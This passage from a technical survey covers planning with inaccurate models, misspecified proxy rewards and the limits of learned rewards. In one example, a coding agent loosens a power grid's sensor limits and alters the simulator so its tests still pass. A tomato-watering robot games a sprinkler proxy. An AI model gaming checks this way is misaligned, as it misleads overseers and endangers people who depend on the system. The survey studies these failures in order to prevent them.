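| 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 0.001 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| 0.0001 | 71.5 | 70.7 |

Doubling the horizon requires a model about four times as accurate. That takes about sixteen times as much data if the error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as sampling errors usually do. This requirement is strict partly because ε stays fixed while returns grow. A tolerance of 0.5 is 6% of the highest possible return at 7.8 steps but 0.7% at 71.5 steps. A designer who accepted reversals of up to 10% of the highest possible return could plan about 12 steps ahead at δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 at δ = 0.0001.

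The formula is exact for the worst case, but the reversals under a particular model can be much smaller. In a three-state example at γ = 0.9, a model with δ = 0.64 had reversals of up to 4.35, against a bound of 8.52, and a model with δ = 0.81 had reversals of up to 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. The less accurate model had smaller reversals because their size depends on which transitions are wrong as well as how wrong they are.

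A planner can also lose more than ε within the safe horizon. Suppose one action keeps the agent in a state with a reward of 1 per step, another has a 2% chance of losing that state permanently, and the model gives both actions a 1% chance. The model's error is δ = 0.01, and it rates the two actions equally, so choosing the riskier one doesn't count as a reversal. But at a horizon of 7.8 steps, that choice loses about 0.94. The simulation lemma guarantees a loss of at most 2ε at the safe horizon, which is 1 in this case.

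### Planning less far ahead

The safe horizon assumes that the planner and the designer use the same discount factor. A designer who cares about the next hundred steps can't make a model safe by judging policies over only eight. The planner can still use a shorter horizon than the designer's, and this sometimes improves the result. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

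Using a short planning horizon can be compared to limiting the complexity of a statistical model to avoid overfitting. If the planner knows the reward and the discount factor γ is 0, the best policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever the transitions are. As γ rises, more policies are optimal under at least one possible transition model, so there are more policies that the planner could wrongly choose because of errors in its estimated model.

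Let h_e be the horizon over which the designer judges the policy and h the planner's horizon. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the loss is

(h_e − h) + 2h²c

The first term accounts for the loss from short-sightedness. The second accounts for the loss from the model's errors and again contains the square of the horizon. The factor c is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the number of times each action appears in the data for each state, and grows slowly with the number of policies that could be optimal. If c stayed fixed as h changed, the bound would be smallest at h = 1/(4c), so four times as much data would double that horizon.

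Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. The designer's discount factor was 0.99, and the data came from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. As the planning discount factor increased, the loss first fell and then rose. The best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of under three steps, and rose with the amount of data.

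The bound correctly implies that the planning horizon should grow with the amount of data, but it greatly overstates how much data a longer horizon needs. For problems of this size, counting all 1,024 deterministic policies and allowing a 5% chance of failure, choosing the horizon by the bound would give two steps only after about 440 samples of each action in each state, whereas the largest datasets in the experiment averaged 25.

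The best horizon depends on the true model, which is unknown, so a designer has to estimate that horizon. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, used two of them to plan at several discount factors, and scored each plan on a model fitted to the third. This method performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every amount of data, although a model fitted to so little data gives a biased score.

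Large learned models show a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent that uses a neural world model to plan a short sequence of actions, takes a step, and plans again from what it observes. With the trained model held fixed, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. Extending the horizon from 6 steps to 20 lowered the return on three of them by 8.8% to 85.8% and multiplied the planning time by three to five. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) also finds that a shorter horizon can help, especially when the agent can't observe the full state.

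### Planning for the worst plausible model

Another defence is to keep the long horizon but plan with many models at once. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed versions of this method. It has four steps:

1. For each state and action, estimate the probabilities of the next states from the observed frequencies.
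2. Surround each estimate with a set 𝒫(s,a) of distributions that are reasonably compatible with the data. The designer chooses the set's size, for example so that it contains the true distribution with 95% confidence.
3. Run value iteration, but value each action under the worst distribution in its set:

   V(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′)V(s′) ]

4. When the values settle, choose the action with the best worst-case value in each state.

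The values converge just as they do in ordinary value iteration.

For the waiting robot, a standard 95% likelihood-based confidence set includes every distribution whose average log-likelihood on the data is within 3.84/(2n) of the maximum, where n is the number of attempts. After one successful wait, the probability that waiting works could be as low as 0.15. After ninety successes in a hundred attempts at cleaning, the probability that cleaning works could be as low as 0.83. In these worst cases, waiting is worth 5.7 and cleaning is worth 8.8, so the robot cleans, and its true return is 8.90 instead of 6.43.

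If every set contains the true distribution, the policy's true return is at least its worst-case value, and no other policy has a higher worst-case value. This rules out the disappointment that the optimizer's curse describes. But if each set has a 95% chance of containing the truth, the chance that all of them do can be much lower. With 20 state-action pairs and independent errors, it is only 36%. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) avoids this problem by constructing a single confidence region for all the unknown parameters.

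The extra computation is small for well-chosen sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, measure the size of a set by KL divergence, which reduces the search for the worst distribution to a search over a single number. Computation then grows only by a factor that depends on the logarithm of the required accuracy. They warn that using a separate interval for each probability can represent the statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies.

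The larger drawback is excessive caution. The recursion works only if the worst case in one state puts no limit on the worst case in another, a condition that Iyengar calls rectangularity. Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know how slippery a floor is, and one number describes the whole floor. A rectangular set of models still lets the floor be slippery wherever slipping is bad and firm wherever a firm grip is bad, so the robot prepares for a floor that can't exist.

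Rectangularity also lets the worst case change each time the robot returns to a state. Iyengar proves that this does not change the value of a policy that uses the same rule at every step. A policy that uses the robot's past experience could do better, because the robot could learn which of the possible floors it is on, but the robust recursion leaves out the value of such learning.

### Staying where the data are

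Robust planning needs a set of distributions for every state and action, which is impractical for a robot whose states and actions are continuous. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler form of pessimism for offline learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset.

MOReL trains four neural networks on the data to predict the next state. It marks a state and action as unknown if any two of the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. It then builds a pessimistic version of the problem, in which any unknown action leads to a HALT state with a large negative reward forever. An ordinary planner then looks for the best policy in this version. If a robot had waited only once, MOReL might mark waiting as unknown, and the robot would clean instead.

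The guarantee applies to an idealised version. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the model's error is at most α for every known state and action, the agent knows the starting distribution, and the planner is exact. The regret is then at most

4γα/(1−γ)² + 2E[γᵀ]/(1−γ)

where T is the step at which the truly best policy first takes an unknown action. The first term has the familiar square of the horizon, but α only covers the known region. At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.001 it is 0.36. The second term is negligible if the best policy stays in known territory. It is 2.4 if that policy leaves at step 20, and 20, the whole range of possible returns, if it leaves at once. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better when the data don't cover what the best policy does.

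The MOReL paper tested its method on four simulated walking and running robots. A planner that used the learned model without a safeguard did well at first, about as well as some earlier offline methods. On three of the robots, its real return could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, which suggests that it had begun to exploit the model's errors. MOReL improved almost steadily, and its return in the pessimistic problem never rose far above its real return.

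The quality of the data still mattered. MOReL's average return on the four robots was 1.5 to 3.7 times as high with data from a partly trained policy as with the same amount of data from random actions.

The practical version loses the guarantee, because networks can agree and still be wrong. Four networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and the planner may then exploit it. The designer also has to choose the threshold. If it is too low, the agent can barely depart from the data, and if it is too high, the safeguard disappears. A pessimistic agent also never learns which unfamiliar actions are good, because it avoids them all.

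*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the same structure but changes the penalty. When a simulated run enters a region where the model is unreliable, the run ends with no further reward. The paper shows that this is equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style problem whose HALT state gives zero reward. This removes the need to choose a large penalty, but zero deters the agent only if it could have received more by continuing. In a task with a reward of -1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, ending the run early would avoid further negative rewards, so the planner would have an incentive to head for regions where the model is unreliable.

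## How much must the designer say about the true objective?

A planner with a perfect model can still do harm if its reward leaves out something the designer values, and designers can rarely avoid such omissions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to business contracts, which are usually incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation, or because covering them all would cost too much. It concludes that researchers should plan for a permanent gap between an AI system's reward and what people want.

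### Features that the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when such a gap is harmful. In their model, a state of the world is a list of features that a person values, such as the revenue, variety and user well-being that a video site produces. More of any feature is better, but the features compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The person's true utility, U, depends on every feature, while the robot's proxy depends on only some of them. The value of U at the state the robot brings about takes the place of the true return.

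If the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its lowest level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes, and raise its score.

This need not be bad for the person, so the model also has to cover what the trade costs. Suppose there are two features that share one unit of resources, x + y = 1, with true utility U = log x + log y and proxy log x. The robot starts at x = 0.1:

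| x | y | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.30 | −2.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.11 | −2.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −4.62 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | −9.21 |

The robot helps up to x = 0.5. Between the last two rows, the proxy rises by 0.01 while true utility falls by 4.6. If nothing stops y from approaching zero, true utility falls without limit.

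Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which this happens for every incomplete proxy, whatever path the robot takes. The first is that, for every u, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have a true utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world is then either impossible or worse than u. The second is that some omitted feature can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, true utility ends up at or below u, however low u is. If the first fails, a robot can maximise some incomplete proxy while true utility keeps returning to a fixed level, no matter how low the features can go.

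Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the example, the sensitivity of x is 1/x, which falls from 10 to about 1 as the robot spends more resources on x, while the sensitivity of y rises from about 1 towards infinity. They prove that the first condition holds if every feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows, provided that utility and cost are sums over features and cost never rises too slowly.

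Omitting a variable from the proxy can be harmless when there are no diminishing returns. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, true utility is x + 2y, resources are limited to x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Each unit of resources moved from x to y raises true utility by 1, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility.

### How far can a missing feature fall?

The second condition matters just as much. If a law keeps y at 0.2 or more, the robot in the table stops at x = 0.8 with a true utility of −1.83, which is higher than at the start. The loss is also limited in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a recommender system. Its true utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four must add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximising only revenue and engagement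 gives about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the system gains nothing by doing it.

Neth similarly objects that the theorem shows optimisation would be ruinous if omitted features could fall far enough, but does not show that they can. He also objects that the first condition excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. Passing true utility through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 does not change the ranking of states, so the robot makes the same mistake, but the theorem no longer applies.

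His replacement, Actual Balance, is simpler. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. A robot that settles on a final state drives omitted features to their minimum, so under this condition it must leave the person worse off than before. In the two-feature example, Actual Balance holds exactly when y can fall below 0.1.

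This assumption is close to the conclusion, but it gives the designer a concrete question. For example, would a video site that had destroyed its users' well-being be worse than the present one, however much revenue it earned? The designer still wouldn't learn how soon the harm would begin, because these results describe only where optimisation ends.

### Two baselines and a threshold

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat a proxy as an incomplete list of what the designer cares about. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must carry to be safe. They study consequentialist rewards, which depend only on the outcome. An outcome can be a long record of everything the agent observes. The agent knows exactly how the world responds to each policy and picks the policy with the highest expected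 proxy reward. The designer must choose the proxy before learning which world the agent is in.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the world or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The primordial value is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about what people want. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

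Marklund and colleagues think the primordial value is close to zero and far below V₀. They set a safety threshold V† between the two and count an expected true reward below it as catastrophic. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would struggle to get any change accepted. The designer could fix this flaw once someone noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

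### The lower bound

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that baseline. If the expected true reward is at least V†, the information that the proxy carries about the true reward satisfies

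I(R; R̂) ≥ (1/p) × [ V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)) ]

The bracketed term is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that lands heads with probability V† and one with probability b. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that whether an outcome is attainable is independent of its true reward.

A special case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome is safe with probability b and attainable with probability 1/L. We can generate the attainable outcomes by giving every outcome a random label from 1 to L, drawing one label, and keeping only the outcomes that have it. The agent then picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy reward.

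The designer doesn't know which label will come up, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first under each of them. For any one label, an uninformative proxy does this with probability b, and raising that probability to V† takes at least the number of bits in the bracket. Outcomes with different labels have independent rewards, so information about one label doesn't help with the others, and the total is at least L times the bracket. Letting the probability vary between labels can't reduce the total below L times the divergence at the average probability, because the divergence is convex. Marklund and colleagues describe the result as a contingency plan, which has to list a safe alternative for every case in which the earlier choices turn out to be unattainable.

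### Is the bound large?

With V† = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the bracket is 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel in plain text. A person's choice between two options gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is about 23 times as many as Gao and colleagues used for their reward models, but collecting that many is feasible.

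The bound becomes prohibitive only with much smaller inputs:

| Attainability | b = 0.01 | b = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 290 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 290 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹² | 290 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 290 terabytes | 1.1 petabytes |

Attainability has far more effect than the baseline, which enters only through a logarithm.

Marklund and colleagues argue that both inputs are tiny in practice. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and test logs, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the contingency plan would have to list many of them, perhaps millions or billions.

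The terabyte figure is the length of a complete description, but the bound depends on the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome. If one outcome in 10¹⁸ is safe, 60 bits are enough, however long the records are. Safe records could be much rarer than that, since nearly all long strings of data are gibberish, but a short rule can exclude gibberish. The theorem doesn't account for such rules because it assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other.

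The same assumption inflates the attainability factor. Suppose each record includes 100 coin tosses that the agent can't influence. Then no record has an attainability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and with b = 0.01 the bound is at least 3 × 10³⁰ bits. But the designer doesn't care how the coins land, and a single instruction to ignore them would cover every outcome.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, which groups outcomes into kinds. All outcomes of one kind share the same true reward, and rewards are independent across kinds. The bound then depends on the attainability of a kind instead of a single outcome. They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In a deterministic world where the outcomes of each kind are either all attainable or all unattainable, the attainability of a kind is no higher than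 that of a single outcome.

The coin tosses break that assumption. The agent may be certain to attain one of the records that differ only in the tosses, but it can't choose which one, because that depends on how the coins land. Counting the kinds of outcome also limits how large the bound can be. Some outcome occurs whatever the agent does, so the attainabilities of all the kinds add up to at least 1. If there are N kinds, at least one has an attainability of 1/N or more. For every kind to have an attainability of one in a billion or less, there must therefore be at least a billion kinds whose values are independent. People's values seem to have much more structure than that. For example, whether hospitals kept their power matters in much the same way across an enormous number of logs.

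A very capable agent might still reach outcomes so unusual that the designer's judgements about ordinary ones no longer apply. The theorem takes the number of independent kinds as given, so it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen. It does show that if judgements generalise badly, the designer must say a lot about the true objective to specify a safe proxy, and that better planning by the agent doesn't reduce this requirement.

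### Goldilocks' law

The lower bound applies to an agent that maximises the proxy completely. Marklund and colleagues also show that a limited amount of optimisation can be useful even when the proxy carries almost no information, a result they call Goldilocks' law. They start from P₀, which picks evenly among the best policies available without any information, and choose the distribution P over policies that maximises

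λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

Here λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent follows P₀ and earns V₀. Suppose there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in P₀ differ in true value. Then for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy carrying at most that much information gives an expected true reward above V₀ at some λ > 0.

The proof builds the proxy by shrinking the true reward by a factor η and adding independent noise to each outcome. With a small enough η, the proxy carries as little information as we like. As λ increases from zero, the expected true reward initially rises at a rate of

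η × (average variance in true value among the policies in P₀)

This is positive because the noise is equally likely to favour good and bad policies, while the small true component always favours good ones. The gain can be very small. If P₀ gives equal probability to two policies worth 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01, and with η = 0.1 the initial rate is only 0.001 per unit of λ.

The theorem also guarantees only that some uninformative proxy helps. A proxy that tends to favour worse policies would do harm from the first step, so the designer needs some reason to think that the proxy tends to favour better ones, as well as a way to choose λ.

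### Sending the information later

The designer in the lower bound has to cover every world in advance. In the special case with a million labels, a designer who could wait to see which label came up would need to find only one safe outcome. If 1% of outcomes are safe, naming the first safe one on the list takes about eight bits on average, instead of the millions needed to cover every label in advance. This works only if the designer can recognise a safe outcome before the agent brings it about. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only a proxy fixed at the start, and they suggest continual updating as one way around it.

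Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already shown that in their model, again assuming smoothly diminishing returns, frequent updates aren't enough by themselves. A robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the designer's best response to the worst such robot is to switch it off at once.

They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted feature only to free resources for features in the proxy. Then, if the proxy includes the features with the highest sensitivity, small increases in the proxy are certain to raise true utility. The designer must update the proxy before the robot moves too far. In the two-feature example, a proxy of log x is right until x reaches 0.5, when the two sensitivities become equal.

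A stronger method reaches the best possible state. At each round, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive features, and the robot holds all the others constant. Suppose U = log x + log y + log z, the three features add up to 1, and the robot starts at (0.1, 0.3, 0.6):

| Round | Proxy | State afterwards | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | −4.017 |
| 1 | log x + log z | (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) | −3.304 |
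| 2 | log x + log y | (0.325, 0.325, 0.35) | −3.298 |

The maximum true utility is −3.296. If the designer had instead kept the first proxy and let y change, the robot would have driven y towards zero, and true utility would have fallen without limit.

Neth objects that this method requires the designer to measure every feature and how much each one currently matters, but people use proxies because they can't do this. Holding a feature constant is also difficult if nobody can measure it. He considers a weaker strategy, in which the designer needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse, and stops the robot and tries a new proxy when they get worse. This strategy doesn't guarantee any improvement. Harm may also appear only after a delay or come from something other than the robot, and the robot must let the designer switch it off.

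### Reading the proxy as evidence

The agent can also interpret a given proxy more cautiously. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment the designer had in mind. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly. She expects dirt paths and grass, and prefers that the robot stay off the grass. In use, the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. If the proxy gives lava a weight of zero, a robot that takes the proxy literally will drive straight through it.

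Rewards in this method are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on each terrain. Let ŵ be the weights in the proxy and φ(ŵ) the average feature counts when the robot optimises them in the training environment. The method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour there. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights w:

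P(w | ŵ) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(ŵ)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(v)) over every proxy v the designer could have chosen. Dividing by Z(w) means w gains support only if ŵ produces better behaviour under w than the other proxies would have.

The training environment has no lava, so the count for lava is zero under every proxy. Lava's weight therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w), and if the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, the robot's beliefs about it don't change. If the prior gives equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and 10, the robot still considers all three equally likely, even though the designer's proxy gives lava a weight of zero. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible true rewards don't have to match the possible proxies, so they can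 include features the designer never thought to use.

A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava will still take the short cut through it if it maximises expected reward, because the average weight is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weights from the posterior and plan for the worst of them, so the robot treats lava as having a weight of −10 and goes around.

The experiments used grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. The robot reliably avoided the lava when each terrain had its own feature. It still mostly avoided it when it had only 50 raw sensor readings per square and no lava feature. All the methods did much worse when the proxy used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

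The method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and calculating Z(w) requires solving a planning problem for each possible proxy. A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They hope that future robots will ask the designer about such cases. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines these rewards as separate evidence, which reduces the number of unfamiliar cases.

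The lower bound of Marklund and colleagues also applies to planning for the worst case, because the worst score an outcome gets from a fixed sample of weights is a function of the outcome, and so is another proxy. The robot avoids the lava because its features let judgements about dirt and grass carry over to new maps, and because those maps usually contain a route over familiar ground. The lower bound assumes that outcomes have independent values, which rules out this carry-over.

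### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

Inverse reward design assumes that the proxy works well in the training environment. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from proxies that already produce bad behaviour there. They keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction g from people's choices, so the repaired reward is R̂ + g. Each round has three steps:

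1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Collect runs of this policy and of a reference policy, such as an older controller, and ask which run in each pair is better.
3. Fit g again to all the choices so far.

When the proxy ranks a pair of runs wrongly, the algorithm could raise the score of the better run or lower the score of the worse one. It uses a penalty that favours lowering, on the theory that most reward hacking comes from proxies that overvalue something. A second penalty discourages changes to runs in pairs that the proxy ranked correctly. Both penalties shrink as evidence accumulates.

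Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, its true return is at least that of the reference policy. The previous round compared the trained policy's runs with the reference policy's, and the repaired reward is consistent with all those choices. If the reference policy had a higher true return, one of its runs would have beaten one of the trained policy's. The repaired reward would then rank that reference run higher, which is impossible if the trained policy is optimal for that reward.

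The proof assumes that the planner is exact, that the choices contain no errors and cover every possible pair of runs, and that people judge a run by how far its actions fall short of the best ones. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing, and a policy that matches a poor reference could still be poor.

The experiments used versions of the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks from Pan and colleagues, along with a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The glucose task swapped the original two rewards, making health the true reward and cost the proxy. After two rounds of repair, the method had a clearly higher true return than every alternative on three of the tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic. It also beat the reference policy on all four. Two rounds took 722 comparisons on the grid and in traffic, 3,042 for glucose and 12,482 for the pandemic.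 Each comparison provides at most one bit, so these repairs needed far less information than the millions of bits in the example above. But the true rewards in these simulators have a simple structure, and the agents are far from able to search all possible outcomes.

The grid also shows that the choice of comparisons matters. Its proxy rewards the robot for visiting a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. An alternative method compared only the trained policy's own runs, which kept showing the robot heading to the sprinkler, so it learned to reward the tomatoes along that route but not the others. After 1,800 comparisons, a method that learned the reward from scratch rewarded standing on a tomato square, which is only a means of watering tomatoes, and the robot stayed on one square.

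In these experiments, a program that knew the true reward made all the choices, with some random errors. Each result averages only three training runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. The true return held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually fell in the glucose task.

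## When is a reward learned from data safe to maximise?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a designer's proxy and correct it with people's choices. Many developers instead learn the whole reward from data. The data may be comparisons, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or demonstrations, as in inverse reinforcement learning, where an algorithm looks for a reward that would explain a person's actions.

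Inverse reinforcement learning needs a behaviour model, a rule for how someone with a given reward would act. The simplest rule is that people act optimally. Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy allow for mistakes, and Karwowski and colleagues used both to vary an agent's optimisation pressure. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), so a higher β means fewer mistakes.

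### Rewards that fit the data equally well

Even unlimited data can be consistent with several rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified which rewards remain possible for each kind of data. If the data are demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person, the remaining rewards differ only by potential-based bonuses and average-preserving shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes. These differences don't change which policies are optimal in that environment.

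A perfect demonstrator's behaviour shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. For example, adding a bonus of 1 for cleaning to the cleaning robot's true reward does not change the best policy. A perfect demonstrator would therefore behave identically under both rewards, although the two rank other policies differently.

Mistakes are informative in comparisons too. Suppose three runs are worth 10, 9 and 0. Someone who always picks the better run reveals only their order, which values of 10, 1 and 0 would fit just as well. An algorithm that learned those values would wrongly prefer an equal chance of the first or third run, worth 5 on average, to the second run. Someone who makes mistakes at the rate the algorithm assumes will pick the first run over the second only 73% of the time, from which the algorithm can infer that the gap is 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that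 unlimited noisy comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward of every possible transition. The proof requires people's mistakes to follow the assumed formula exactly.

Ambiguity in a learned reward can be harmless in one environment but matter in another. Suppose an action in a simulator leads to either of two states with equal chance. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes fit demonstrations there as well as rewards of 101 and −99, since both pairs average 1. If the first outcome has only a 40% chance in the real world, the second pair averages −19. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the transitions change, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average under the new transitions. This result requires rewards that can vary with the next state. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

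*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that planning for the worst reward that fits the data can fail completely in a new environment if rewards have no size limit. In its example, every policy does arbitrarily badly under some reward that fits the data, so the worst case gives no basis for choosing between them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to beliefs. An agent's behaviour doesn't fully reveal how it thinks the world works, which limits predictions of what it will do elsewhere.

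### When low test error guarantees low regret

Designers usually check a learned reward on data they held back from training. Let D(s,a) be the share of the data at state s and action a, and let ε be the learned reward's average absolute error over D. Whether a small ε makes the reward safe to maximise depends on how D compares with the states and actions a policy can reach.

With occupancies scaled to sum to one, the return is an average reward. Write μ* for the occupancy of the truly best policy and μ̂ for that of the policy that maximises the learned reward. Because the second policy has the highest learned return, its regret is at most

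Σ [μ*(s,a) − μ̂(s,a)] × [R(s,a) − R̂(s,a)]

The two occupancies can't differ by more than 1 at any state and action. If each state and action makes up at least a share D_min of the data, then

regret ≤ ε/D_min

So for any data that cover everything, a low enough test error guarantees a regret as small as the designer likes.

The guarantee fails if the designer sets the test error ε first, because all of the error can fall on the state-action pairs that a bad policy visits, as in the earlier example with 1,000 pairs. With rewards between 0 and 1, this can happen whenever some bad policy visits only pairs that together make up at most a share ε of the data. Better data collection may not prevent this in a large environment. If there are 1,000 ways to fail that have no state-action pairs in common, the pairs for at least one of them make up at most 0.1% of the data, whatever the designer collects.

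Suppose the cleaning robot's data contain 900 steps of resting, 95 of cleaning, 4 of waiting and 1 of spilling. All four waiting steps were recorded at night, when the dirty room looked clean, so the learned reward for waiting is 1 instead of 0. The other three rewards are correct, so the average error over the 1,000 steps is 0.004.

At γ = 0.9, waiting forever earns an average of 1 under the learned reward. Cleaning once and then resting earns 0.9, because the first step earns nothing. The robot therefore waits forever, and its true return is 0 instead of 0.9. The regret bound is 0.004/0.001 = 4, which is more than the robot could lose, so it guarantees nothing. With 250 steps of each action, the same mistake would have produced a test error of 0.25. An error of 0.004 on those balanced data would have limited the regret to 0.016.

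Low error in a learned reward is easier to rely on when the agent makes a single choice and can't affect which situations arise. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) analyses this case by separating situations where the best action leads the second best by a wide margin from those where it leads by a narrow one. An error reduces the reward obtained only if it changes the chosen action. If the best action leads by more than η, the agent chooses wrongly only when the error on some action is at least η/2. If there are only two actions and the lead is smaller than η, the wrong choice loses at most η in reward. The data must still cover both actions.

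A common alternative to average error is accuracy, the share of comparisons that the reward model gets right. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, there are reward models at those levels where the more accurate one raises the true reward much more slowly. This happens when the more accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the initial policy tends to produce, so training has only small score differences to learn from. Accuracy therefore doesn't tell a designer how quickly a reward model will help, even when the model does no harm.

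### What regularisation changes

A penalty for straying from the base policy reduces the need for data on everything. Consider a single choice among answers, with test data drawn from the base policy π₀. If the penalty is w times the KL divergence, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(R̂(y)/w)

If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/w). The average error under the new policy is then at most exp(1/w) × ε. Since the new policy's learned return is at least as high as the base policy's, its true return can be lower by at most

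(1 + exp(1/w)) × ε

With ε = 0.004, this is 0.015 at w = 1 and 0.22 at w = 0.25. At w = 0.1 it is 88, which is no guarantee. Even the strong penalty guarantees only that the new policy is not much worse than the base policy, which might itself be poor.

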